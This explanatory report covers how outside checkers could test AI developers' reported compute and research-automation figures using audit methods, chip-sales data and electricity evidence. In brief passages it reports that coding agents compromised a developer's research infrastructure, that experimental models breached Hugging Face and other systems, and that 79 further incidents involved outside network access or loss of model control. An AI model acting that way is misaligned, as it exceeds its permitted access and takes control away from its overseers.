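# Checking AI developers' reported compute and research activity against outside evidence

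## What AI developers report about compute and research, and why outsiders would check it

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have begun to publish figures on how much computing power, or "compute", they use and how much of their research AI systems now carry out. Most of these reports are voluntary. Laws proposed in the United States during 2026 would make them compulsory, and a California bill would also let the state limit what developers do with their compute, based partly on figures the developers supply.

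Financial auditors face this problem too, because companies keep their own books. One remedy is to estimate a figure from independent data and ask questions when the reported figure is far from the estimate. AI development also produces plenty of independent data. Developers buy or rent chips, the chips draw electricity, and the people who use them appear on payrolls. A checker can use this data to look for a misstatement, which is any difference between the reported figure and the true one, whether from error or intent.

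### How compute is counted

AI models run on specialized chips, often called GPUs, that do many multiplications and additions at once. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip now commonly used as a standard for comparison, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Analysts convert other chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their 8-bit speeds, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. H100e measure capacity and FLOP measure work done, much as kilowatts measure the size of a power plant and kilowatt-hours the electricity it has produced.

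Developers use this capacity mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it does its tasks well, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a customer. Research compute is the capacity used for training and experiments, including the many that lead nowhere, rather than for serving users.

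Inference overlaps with research and training. When a company's own researchers have an AI system write code for them, the chips are running inference for research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The chips spend much of their time generating those attempts, which is the same kind of computation as inference but counts as training.

A single identity connects the machines to the work:

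$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{on-paper speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{time}$$

Utilization is the share of the on-paper speed that a workload achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data, wait for each other and break down. Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% utilization. The training run would use 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The same cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in several laws, after about 20 days.

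Mixing up number formats in this arithmetic can produce a large difference even when nobody has lied. An H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so 40% utilization measured against its 16-bit speed is the same as 20% measured against its 8-bit speed. A checker who confuses the two will be off by a factor of two.

A "share of compute" can also mislead if the unit isn't stated, because a developer can measure it in chip-hours (chips × time) or in operations. If safety research gets 20% of chip-hours, but its small, irregular experiments reach only half the utilization of everything else, its share of operations is 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%. Both numbers are correct, so if a law refers to a share of computing power without naming the unit, the developer can choose which one to report.

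### What developers report, or would have to report

The European Union's AI Act already requires the provider of a general-purpose model to record the model's training compute in technical documentation that regulators can demand, and to notify the European Commission when that compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that models above this threshold pose "systemic risk" and places further duties on their providers. The Commission has issued its own rules for estimating training compute.

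California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, uses compute more narrowly, to determine which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). It does not require developers to report compute regularly.

Reports on research activity are newer. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a voluntary account of how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains several kinds of figure:

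- how much researchers use agents: the daily cost of that use at the prices customers pay, the running time of agents compared with human working time, and how many agents a person runs at once
- how much researchers produce, such as code and experiments per person
- what the agents work on, sorted into categories that the research group Epoch AI drew up, and how often they succeed, by the time a human would need for the task
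- how the company divided GPUs between classes of model in one type of training, during weeks when it had restricted work on Astra, then its newest model.

The numbers in the text are mostly medians, ratios and percentage changes, which are harder to check from outside because chip sales and electricity use are evidence of totals. OpenAI is fairly open about other limits. The usage metrics cover most but not all agent use, and "researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Code output is easy to count, but its relation to research progress is uncertain. The company also wants such tracking to become compulsory for itself and its competitors, citing concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors.

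*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), outlines a compulsory version. It would apply to developers that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report on the automation of their research every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI modelled this on the quarterly and event-driven filings that listed companies make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

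ARI's ranking of metrics is the useful part for a checker. Filings would rely mainly on measures that an auditor can test, above all the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four broad categories of research activity. Developers would also report what fraction of the AI systems' output a human examined. Developers' estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI did, could only supplement these measures. The ranking seems right, but an auditor can check a compute share only once somebody has defined "autonomous", and ARI leaves such measurement rules to the regulator.

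ARI's filings would also be confidential. The public would see only summaries in one category (safety, evaluation and oversight) and a periodic government report that combines all developers. Academics and journalists could not check most of the figures, so the government and the verifiers it accredits would have to do it. In October, ARI followed up with a framework devoted to disclosure. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

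California has gone furthest in attaching consequences to developers' reported figures. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent verification throughout a model's development and state authority to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On December 7 State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving companies but has not named them.

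Accounts of the bill's limits differ. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a standing cap on the share of compute that a company may devote to self-improvement, which the state's Office of Emergency Services would review every quarter. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published by the same outlet a day later, describes powers that the office could use only after certain findings, such as that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security. These powers would include limiting research and development and requiring a minimum percentage of compute for reducing risks. Developers would have a reason to understate their self-improvement compute every month under a standing cap, while conditional powers would give them a reason to avoid figures that might trigger those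 powers.

The main federal bills regulate models more than the use of computing capacity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before a release. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary of the July version of FRONTIER lists model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, but not a regular compute report.

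Compute helps determine which developers such a bill covers. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes an earlier draft that applied roughly to developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller federal bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, comes closer to ARI's idea. According to a summary from Rep. Whitesides' office, it would let federal evaluators request developers' internal metrics on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review and the methods behind those estimates.

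### Who would do the checking

SB 53 rests on a principle that its supporters call "trust but verify". Developers hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, argues that California still has to strengthen the evaluation and assessment bodies this depends on. Recent events make verification look more necessary. In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of models under development and did not disclose this promptly. According to Bonta, as reported by The San Francisco Focal, experimental models breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and other systems during the summer. OpenAI then acknowledged 79 other incidents involving access to outside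 networks or loss of control of models.

External auditors that AI developers plan to hire could also check reported compute. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have agreed with the White House to hire such auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments cover model safety, technical controls and board review, but don't mention compute. Auditors already working at a company could check compute figures fairly easily, but only if the contract, which the company writes, includes them.

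Other outsiders already have internal access to AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

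The proposed laws would add checkers with legal backing, which raises the question of who would pay them. Becker has said that the cost of independent evaluation under the California bill is still undecided. ARI would have government examiners do the work at first because, it says, no healthy market of private verifiers exists. If one emerges, developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set percentage of its revenue from any one developer.

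Everyone else, including academics, journalists, investors, rival companies and foreign governments, has to work from public information. They see much less, but a developer has no influence over their contracts. Outside evidence also helps a checker with full access, because a company's internal dashboards all draw on the same records, and anything left out of those records will be missing from every dashboard.

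### Four questions about any figure

Auditors break the question "Is this number right?" into narrower claims because it is too vague to check. For compute, four claims cover most of the question. For example, a developer might report 1,000,000 H100e, with 15% used for safety research.

To test whether the million reported machines exist, a checker starts from the report and looks for them. Some may still be on order, or in a warehouse until a data center has power.

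*Is anything left out?* To answer this, the checker has to start from outside evidence, such as a chip shipment or a rented building, and see whether it appears in the report, because inspecting the reported machines won't reveal an unreported one. Omissions can be innocent. For example, OpenAI's metrics miss some agent use because its researchers' tools change faster than its tracking of them.

A developer's compute figure can be wrong even if every reported chip exists and no chip is left out of the report. The developer may have overestimated utilization, assumed the wrong number format, or counted a month of repairs as running time.

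*Is it in the right category?* This is the hardest of the four questions to answer from outside, because the category often depends on what somebody meant to do. For example, OpenAI reports that in the weeks after July 20, 2026, when it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it kept running some reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models. According to a note to the chart, most of this compute was "intended to test the implementation of safety and security improvements". That description may be fair, but an electricity meter would show only that the company was training its most advanced model, not what the training was for.

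The compute reported in each category also changes when new restrictions take effect. After OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra in August, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class work fell sharply, and the number assigned to other models rose by most of that amount. OpenAI concludes that compute under a new control will move to other uses. Under a legal cap, some compute would really move, but some might only be relabeled.

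### When it pays to report too little, and when too much

A checker needs to know whether a developer would benefit from overstating or understating its compute and research activity, because that determines which of the four questions deserves the most effort.

| Reported figure | Who acts on it | The developer gains by reporting | Question to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | Regulators with a threshold (10²⁵ in the EU, 10²⁶ in California) | Too little | Is anything left out? |
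| Compute for self-improving AI | A regulator with a cap | Too little | Is it in the right category? |
| Total compute | Investors, customers and recruits | Too much | Does it exist? |
| Compute for safety | The public, or a regulator with a required minimum | Too much | Is it in the right category? |

Thresholds matter most to developers near them. A company whose true figure is 5 × 10²⁶ would have to hide four fifths of its training compute to escape SB 53's definition, while one at 1.1 × 10²⁶ would only have to leave out a tenth, perhaps by not counting some early stage of training. It is probably not worthwhile for the largest developers to underreport their compute to avoid the definition.

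A cap on a share is more troublesome, because a share has two parts and a developer can bend either. Suppose the cap is 20% (an invented number), and a developer with 1,000,000 H100e uses 250,000 of them, or 25%, for self-improvement. It could bring the reported share down to 20% in three ways:

- It could relabel 50,000 H100e of self-improvement work as something else. The reported total stays exactly right.
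- It could leave a cluster of 62,500 H100e that does such work out of the report altogether. The reported total is then about 6% too low.
- It could report capacity that does not exist and inflate the total to 1,250,000 H100e, which is 25% too high.

Chip sales and electricity data can test the reported total, so they have a fair chance of exposing the inflated one. They would have to be accurate to within a few percent to reveal the missing cluster. However accurate they are, they can't detect the relabeling, because it doesn't change the total. Relabeling is also the easiest of the three for the developer, since it doesn't require inventing machines and the people doing it may half believe the new label. The same applies when a developer relabels work to make its safety share look generous.

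Penalties would somewhat change developers' incentives. ARI proposes punishing knowingly false statements and failures to keep records, protecting developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and never penalizing a truthful disclosure by itself. But what regulators find in a filing could still lead to heavier reporting duties, so a developer with alarming but accurate numbers would have something to lose by filing them.

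Figures on how much research AI systems do are the ones for which it is hardest to tell whether a developer would rather overstate or understate them. In its September account, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" on schedule. When a company has a public target like that, high figures appeal to investors and recruits. Under a cap on self-improvement, the same figures would count against it. Another California bill, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, would temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI, and a developer subject to that pause would want its figures as close to zero as possible. If reported AI research activity fell soon after such a law took effect, the law could have worked or the reporting could have changed, and a checker would need outside evidence to tell which.

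## How auditors test a reported figure against their own expectation

In an analytical procedure, auditors compare a reported figure with their own independent estimate, which they call an expectation. The main alternative is a test of details, in which auditors pick individual items, such as invoices, and trace each one to a contract, a delivery or a payment.

Someone outside an AI developer can rarely run tests of details, because they need the company's records. Even an auditor with full access can use analytical procedures to look for omissions. An auditor who worries that a shop has left out some of its sales can estimate them from its floor space. That example comes from the PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the standard for audits of US-listed companies. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is the US audit regulator.)

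Many other countries follow ISA 520, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Australia's audit standard setter, the AUASB, reproduces much of its text in *Auditing Standard ASA 520 Analytical Procedures* (2021). The US and international standards describe much the same procedure and share the premise that relationships between data will continue unless the auditor knows a reason why they shouldn't. For example, a landlord with the same buildings and rents as last year should collect about as much income. If the reported income is much higher, the cause may be a misstatement, an unusual transaction, a change in the business or in the accounting, or chance.

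### The four steps, for a landlord

Rental income is one of ISA 520's own examples, and it works well because the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a landlord with 1,000 apartments reports $18.3 million of rental income for the year. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The auditor first builds an expectation from the number of apartments, the share that tenants occupied and the average rent:

$$1{,}000 \times 95\% \times \$1{,}500 \times 12 \text{ months} = \$17.1 \text{ million}$$

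The second step is to decide how large a difference to accept without investigating. This investigation threshold depends mainly on materiality, which is roughly the size of misstatement that could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The auditor also has to allow for small misstatements that add up to a large one. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), an older British edition of the standard, explains that the riskier the figure, the smaller the difference the auditor can accept. For this landlord, the auditor chooses $400,000, or about 2.3% of the expectation.

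The threshold also has to allow for error in the expectation itself. If the true occupancy could be two percentage points higher or lower than 95%, the expectation could be off by $360,000, so a $400,000 threshold is only just large enough. If occupancy could be off by five points, the error grows to $900,000, and the auditor would keep investigating gaps caused by a wrong occupancy estimate. Raising the threshold to $900,000 would stop these false alarms but let material misstatements through, so the auditor needs better occupancy data instead. Together, the expectation's error and the threshold determine the smallest misstatement that the check can reliably detect.

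Third, the auditor compares the two figures. The landlord reported $1.2 million more than the auditor expected, a difference of three times the threshold. This doesn't yet mean that the landlord misstated anything.

In the fourth step, the auditor investigates the difference, which includes rechecking the expectation for mistakes and questioning the landlord. The landlord explains that the reported figure includes parking fees. Under AS 2305, the auditor should ordinarily look for other evidence that such an answer is true. The parking contracts cover 400 spaces at $150 a month, or $720,000 a year. The explanation is true but leaves $480,000 unexplained, which is still above the threshold. The auditor goes through the bank receipts and finds that 320 tenants paid their January rent early and that the landlord counted it as December income. The early rent accounts for the remaining difference,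 and counting it in December is a misstatement because it belongs to the following year.

An auditor who accepted the parking explanation without working out how much of the difference it accounted for would have missed this. When nobody can explain a difference, the auditor has to test the figure another way and consider that the unexplained difference may itself indicate higher risk.

Auditors can estimate a developer's compute with the same kind of multiplication, using chips instead of apartments, utilization instead of occupancy, and rated chip speed instead of rent. Choosing the threshold is harder because accountants have long practice in judging materiality, while compute reports have no such history. One sensible approach is to set a tighter threshold when the reported figure is close to a legal limit.

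### What makes an expectation precise

An expectation is precise if an accurate figure would rarely differ much from it. The more precise the expectation, the more likely it is that a large difference comes from a misstatement. Precision depends mostly on how stable the relationship is between the reported figure and the data used to predict it, how detailed those data are, and whether the reporting company controls them.

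A simple model can work well when the relationship between figures is stable. For example, if a company has a known number of employees on fixed rates of pay, the auditor can multiply the two to get very close to the total wage bill. Using typical profit margins to check revenue gives weaker evidence, because margins move with prices and the mix of products sold. According to PCAOB guidance, relationships are easier to predict in a stable business than in a changing one, totals over a period are easier to predict than balances on a single date, and spending is harder to predict when managers have discretion over it.

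An AI developer's research compute last quarter is a poor basis for predicting this quarter's. The business changes quickly, managers decide from week to week what research to run, and developers often report capacity as of a single date. ISA 520 uses research spending as an example of something an auditor would expect to predict less consistently. Physical relationships are more reliable because a given chip model has a fixed theoretical speed and a cluster can't run without drawing power. A checker will usually get a better expectation by calculating it from machines and electricity than by extending a trend.

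The landlord's accounts show the benefit of detailed data. The early January rent was 2.8% of the expected income for the year, but 34% of the $1.425 million expected for December. An auditor with monthly figures would have spotted the excess immediately. Monthly figures would not have helped if the landlord had instead added $40,000 to every month, because each month's excess would have been 2.8%.

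Checking each site separately exposes errors that cancel out in the total. Suppose a flood empties one of the landlord's buildings, losing $600,000 in rent, and the landlord invents $600,000 of rent in another. If the auditor assumed normal occupancy everywhere, the total would match the expectation exactly, but one building would be $600,000 below its own expectation and the other $600,000 above. A companywide total for compute can hide errors in the same way, so a checker should ask the developer for figures by data center and by month.

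Auditors don't always recognize that more detailed data makes an expectation more precise. *Auditors' Assessment and Incorporation of Expectation Precision in Evidential Analytical Procedures* (McDaniel and Simmons, 2007) describes an experiment in which auditors rated the precision of various expectations. Overall, the auditors considered both how predictable the figure was and how detailed the data was. But when the figure was hard to predict, their ratings did not reflect whether the data was detailed or coarse. Compute is hard to predict, so people checking it could easily make the same mistake and trust a rough annual estimate as much as a careful monthly one.

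Who controls the data matters most when somebody may be cheating. A landlord who invents tenants will add them to the occupancy spreadsheet as well as the accounts, so an expectation built from that spreadsheet would match the false income. Electricity meters in the apartments would be better evidence, because the utility reads them and an invented tenant uses no power. When the data come from inside the company, PCAOB guidance is for auditors to consider whether the people who produced them were independent of those responsible for the reported figure, and whether anyone has audited the data.

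In the extreme case, an auditor builds the expectation from the figure under test, which the PCAOB calls "circular auditing". In compute estimates, this can go unnoticed because the figure passes through several sources. For example, a developer announces the size of a data center, a newspaper prints the number, an analyst copies it into a database, and a checker then treats the database as independent evidence. The checker has to find out who originally measured each input. A cloud provider's written answer is useful, provided it comes directly to the checker.

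### Fixing the expectation before seeing the report

People who have just seen a number tend to make estimates close to it, a bias known as anchoring. Auditors are prone to it because they usually know the client's figure before they start. They also rely heavily on the client's figures from the year before, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, a digest of research on auditors' benchmarks. If auditors anchor on the client's figure, their expectation may agree with it for that reason alone, and comparing the two would not test the figure.

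Suppose a checker estimates a training run's compute from the number of chips, their utilization and the number of days, and each of these could reasonably be 10% higher or lower. Taking the low value every time gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27% below the central estimate, while the high values give 33% above it. A checker who has the developer's number in mind could match it almost anywhere in that range and defend each choice.

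The usual reply to this criticism is that the auditor should set the expectation first. For a compute report, this means writing down the inputs, their sources, the formula and the threshold, and dating the document before opening the report. Using one formula for every developer and quarter also helps, because the auditor then can't adjust it to suit a particular result. If the developer has already announced its figure, a colleague who hasn't seen it can choose the uncertain inputs.

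The investigation might show that the expectation was wrong, for instance because the checker counted a building that has no power yet. The checker can then correct it, but should keep the original version and record the reason for the change. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the checker fixed an error or just moved the expectation closer to the reported figure. AS 2305 already requires something similar when the procedure is the main test of an important claim. The auditor must document the expectation, the result of the comparison and any further work on the differences.

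### The same test for physical quantities

Accountants use this procedure for physical quantities as well as for money. Many companies publish how many tonnes of greenhouse gas they emit, and the international standard for checking those statements has been ISAE 3410. Some of the expectations can be very accurate because they rest on chemistry. For example, burning a liter of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a trucking company that bought 10 million liters in a year should have emitted about 27,000 tonnes. A report of 24,000 tonnes would be 11% too low, unless the company resold some of the fuel or still had some in storage.

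A compute report is more like an emissions statement than a set of financial accounts, because it gives a physical quantity that leaves traces in purchases and energy use. But converting energy use into compute is less reliable than converting fuel use into emissions. The number of operations per kilowatt-hour varies widely with the chip and how well the software uses it, so a checker has no single factor like the one that converts litres of diesel into emissions.

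How hard the checker has to work depends on the level of assurance. Under reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary financial audit, the practitioner gives an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. Under limited assurance the practitioner says only that nothing came up to suggest that it is materially wrong. ISAE 3410 sets different requirements for analytical procedures at each level:

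| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The practitioner develops one, with no set precision | It must be precise enough to identify possible material misstatements |
| Large difference | The practitioner asks the company and considers whether the answer calls for more work | The practitioner asks the company, obtains evidence about the answer and does other work as needed |

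Suppose the trucking company says the missing 1.1 million liters are still in its tanks. A practitioner giving limited assurance could accept that answer if it seemed plausible, but reasonable assurance would require checking the tanks or the storage records.

ISSA 5000, a standard for sustainability reports of all kinds, replaces ISAE 3410 and keeps both levels of assurance. It takes effect on December 15, 2026, according to Ciferi, an audit vendor. Lawmakers who want independent evaluators to "verify" compute reports face the same choice between levels. If the law doesn't name one, a developer could comply with a limited review in which nobody tests its explanations.

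### How well these tests catch errors and fraud

Researchers usually measure how well analytical procedures detect errors by planting errors in accounts that they treat as correct. They change a figure by a known amount, run the procedure and check whether it flags an error. They count false alarms as well as misses, because a procedure that flagged everything would never miss an error but would be useless.

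In the 1980s, researchers simulated the simplest procedures, the rules of thumb that auditors were applying to annual figures, mostly when planning an audit. They concluded that these rules were probably not reliable enough to justify cutting back on detailed tests. Such rules can be good at pointing to errors, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the accounts are right. Similarly, when a compute check has a wide margin of error, a match is only weak evidence that the reported figure is right.

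Better methods and more detailed data make these tests more effective. In a simulation published in *The Accounting Review*, Knechel planted overstatements and looked for them with regression, which estimates the usual relationship between figures from past data. The simulation then calculated how many individual items an auditor would still have to sample and the remaining risk of missing an error. Audits that included regression were more effective than audits without any analytical procedure, and monthly data improved the results greatly.

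*The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, by Law and Willett, reports similar results from simulations. Random noise in the data made errors harder to detect, but a more detailed model of the process behind the data seemed to make up for it. This is encouraging for checking compute, where the checker can't remove the noise but can model chips, sites and dates separately.

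More recently, Li, Fisher and Falta (2021), in *The effectiveness of artificial neural networks applied to analytical procedures*, tried machine learning on several companies from a single industry, adding industry and economic data to the companies' own. Neural networks missed considerably fewer errors than the other methods. The researchers recommend considering them when missed errors are the auditor's main concern. This approach would be hard to apply to AI developers, because there are few of them and their reports go back only a short time.

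Fraud can also be harder to detect than a planted error, because a dishonest manager can adjust several accounts at once so that the usual relationships between them still hold. For this reason, AS 2305 describes analytical procedures on their own as "not well suited to detecting fraud". It also says that they are unlikely to be enough for any significant risk of material misstatement.

Outside measures can still reveal fraud if the manager has not adjusted them too. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, studied companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged with reporting false revenue in at least one annual report. They paired each one with an uncharged competitor and, for both, compared revenue growth with growth in physical capacity, such as stores or warehouse space, from the year before the fraud to its first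 year. Revenue growth exceeded capacity growth by significantly more at the fraudulent companies. This gap remained a significant indicator of fraud when the researchers added other known warning signs to their model.

This is probably the best evidence that the approach can work in this field, because chip and electricity data also measure capacity. However, the companies in the study published their own capacity figures, and apparently few thought to falsify them to match. Developers that know a regulator is comparing their reported compute with their buildings would have more reason to make the two agree. They would find it harder to adjust data from a utility or a chip supplier.

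The paired design also makes the test look more useful than it would be in practice, because half of the companies in the sample were fraudulent. If 20 of 1,000 companies commit fraud, a test that flags 60% of the fraudulent companies and 20% of the honest ones (invented rates) would flag 12 fraudulent companies and 196 honest ones, so only about 6% of the flags would be right. A regulator of thousands of companies might give up on such a test. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a regulator could follow up every flag and accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

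A newer study, Brazel and Jones's *Auditor Use of Benchmarks to Assess Fraud Risk*, found an even better warning sign. Of the benchmarks that audit standards suggest, the best indicator of fraud was how far a company's revenue growth exceeded its industry's. Fraudulent companies outgrew their industries by 17.2% on average, compared with 4.8% for other companies, according to the American Accounting Association. Yet only 40% of the auditors surveyed said they used industry data in their preliminary procedures.

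Industry averages would be less useful for AI, since a few developers account for much of the industry's growth and a real breakthrough in chip supply could put one of them far ahead. But the more general finding also applies to AI: benchmarks from outside the company's accounts work better than either last year's balances or relationships within those accounts.

Brazel and Schmidt (2019) note in *Do Auditors and Audit Committees Lower Fraud Risk by Constraining Inconsistencies* that earlier research suggests auditors are bad at noticing such gaps unprompted. A compute check should therefore make the comparison a fixed step with a numerical threshold rather than rely on someone noticing that the figures look odd.

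### Attempts to tighten the standards

The PCAOB tried to replace AS 2305 in 2024. The board's chair at the time explained in CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* that inspectors had seen auditors develop expectations that were too imprecise or fail to set any threshold. The June 12 proposal would have banned circular auditing and strengthened the rules on when auditors must investigate a difference and how they decide whether it is a misstatement. In its comment letter, the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for US audit firms, supported the aim of modernizing the standard and offered suggestions on the details (CAQ, 2024).

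The board has not adopted the proposal and is no longer working on it. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reports that new leaders dropped nearly all of the pending projects in May 2026. After a public consultation, the board drew up a new agenda, which includes the auditor's responsibilities for fraud. The November 2026 version of the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* does not list analytical procedures. The old AS 2305 therefore remains in force, largely as the accounting profession wrote it before the PCAOB took it over in 2003.

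The international standard, ISA 520, is closer to changing. In August 2026 the IAASB published a draft revision, which the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarizes. Under the draft, auditors would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement. Their threshold for investigating differences from that expectation could not exceed performance materiality, an amount that auditors set below full materiality to leave room for errors they don't find. They would have to investigate every difference above the threshold until they could determine whether a misstatement exists.

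None of these standards binds someone who checks an AI developer's compute, so people writing rules for such checks can borrow from both drafts without waiting for either board. The most valuable parts to borrow would be the ban on circular expectations and the duty to settle each large difference. Before borrowing the cap on the threshold, they would need to define materiality for compute. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) gives December 15, 2026 as the deadline for comments on the international draft, and the new rules would apply no sooner than about 18 months after the board approves them.

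## Chip sales and purchase records

A few companies sell nearly all of the world's AI chips, and most of them report revenue to investors every quarter. A developer that understates its compute can't change Nvidia's accounts, which makes those accounts a good start for an independent expectation. But they cover sales to everyone, so the checker has to narrow them down to one developer:

$$\text{chips used} = \text{chips sold} \times \text{owner's share} \times \text{share running} \times \text{developer's share}$$

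The company that owns the chips is often not the developer that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind gets most of its chips from Google. If a developer uses chips from several owners, the checker repeats the calculation for each owner and adds the results.

Epoch AI publishes estimates for the whole chain in three datasets, called AI Chip Sales, AI Chip Owners and AI Chip Users. They are probably the best public starting point, partly because Epoch also publishes its code, which lets checkers change any input they disagree with.

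### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from revenue like this. It first subtracts networking equipment, which has made up 15–20% of the revenue in recent years, and a few percent for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest between chip models, mostly using comments from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an average price for that model.

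The price is the least certain input. Suppose Nvidia earned $40 billion (an invented figure) from B200s, part of the Blackwell generation that it began selling in late 2024. Epoch puts the price between $33,000 and $42,000 per chip, so the revenue could represent 950,000 to 1.21 million chips, or 2.4 to 3.1 million H100e at about 2.5 H100e each.

Outsiders had one good chance to test such a model when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total chip count was only 2% too low because the two errors nearly canceled out. In H100e, the model was about 7% too low because it undercounted Blackwells, which are much more powerful than Hoppers. Separately, Epoch AI found a bug in its code that set Nvidia's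 prices for 2024 and 2025 too high and so lowered the chip counts.

Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, and these have no public sales price. Google buys its chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025, based on Broadcom's revenue. It works out the price from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin:

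$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1 - \text{margin}}$$

A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin, which is Epoch's central guess. Epoch's range for the margin is 50% to 65%, which would put the price between $10,000 and $14,300. The margin alone can therefore change the estimated number of chips by about 40%.

Epoch did worse with Amazon's Trainium chips. In early January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large data centers and a rough guess at their share of the total. A month later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch now relies mainly on Amazon's number, which is surely more accurate. But if Amazon had to file a compute report, Epoch's estimate couldn't serve as an independent check on it, because the estimate comes mainly from Amazon.

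### From chips to owners

Nvidia's filings give only limited evidence of who owns its chips. According to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026), three unnamed direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. These customers may not be the biggest cloud companies, because Nvidia's definition of a direct customer includes distributors and manufacturers that build the chips into servers and sell them on.

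Nvidia's breakdown by type of customer is more useful. In the latest quarter, "hyperscale" customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its data center revenue, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In earlier disclosures, this group seems to have consisted of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. For sales through intermediaries, Nvidia has to estimate the final customer from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

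Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the total among the five companies. Bloomberg analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta as of January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Microsoft's figure is roughly twice Meta's in both sets of estimates.

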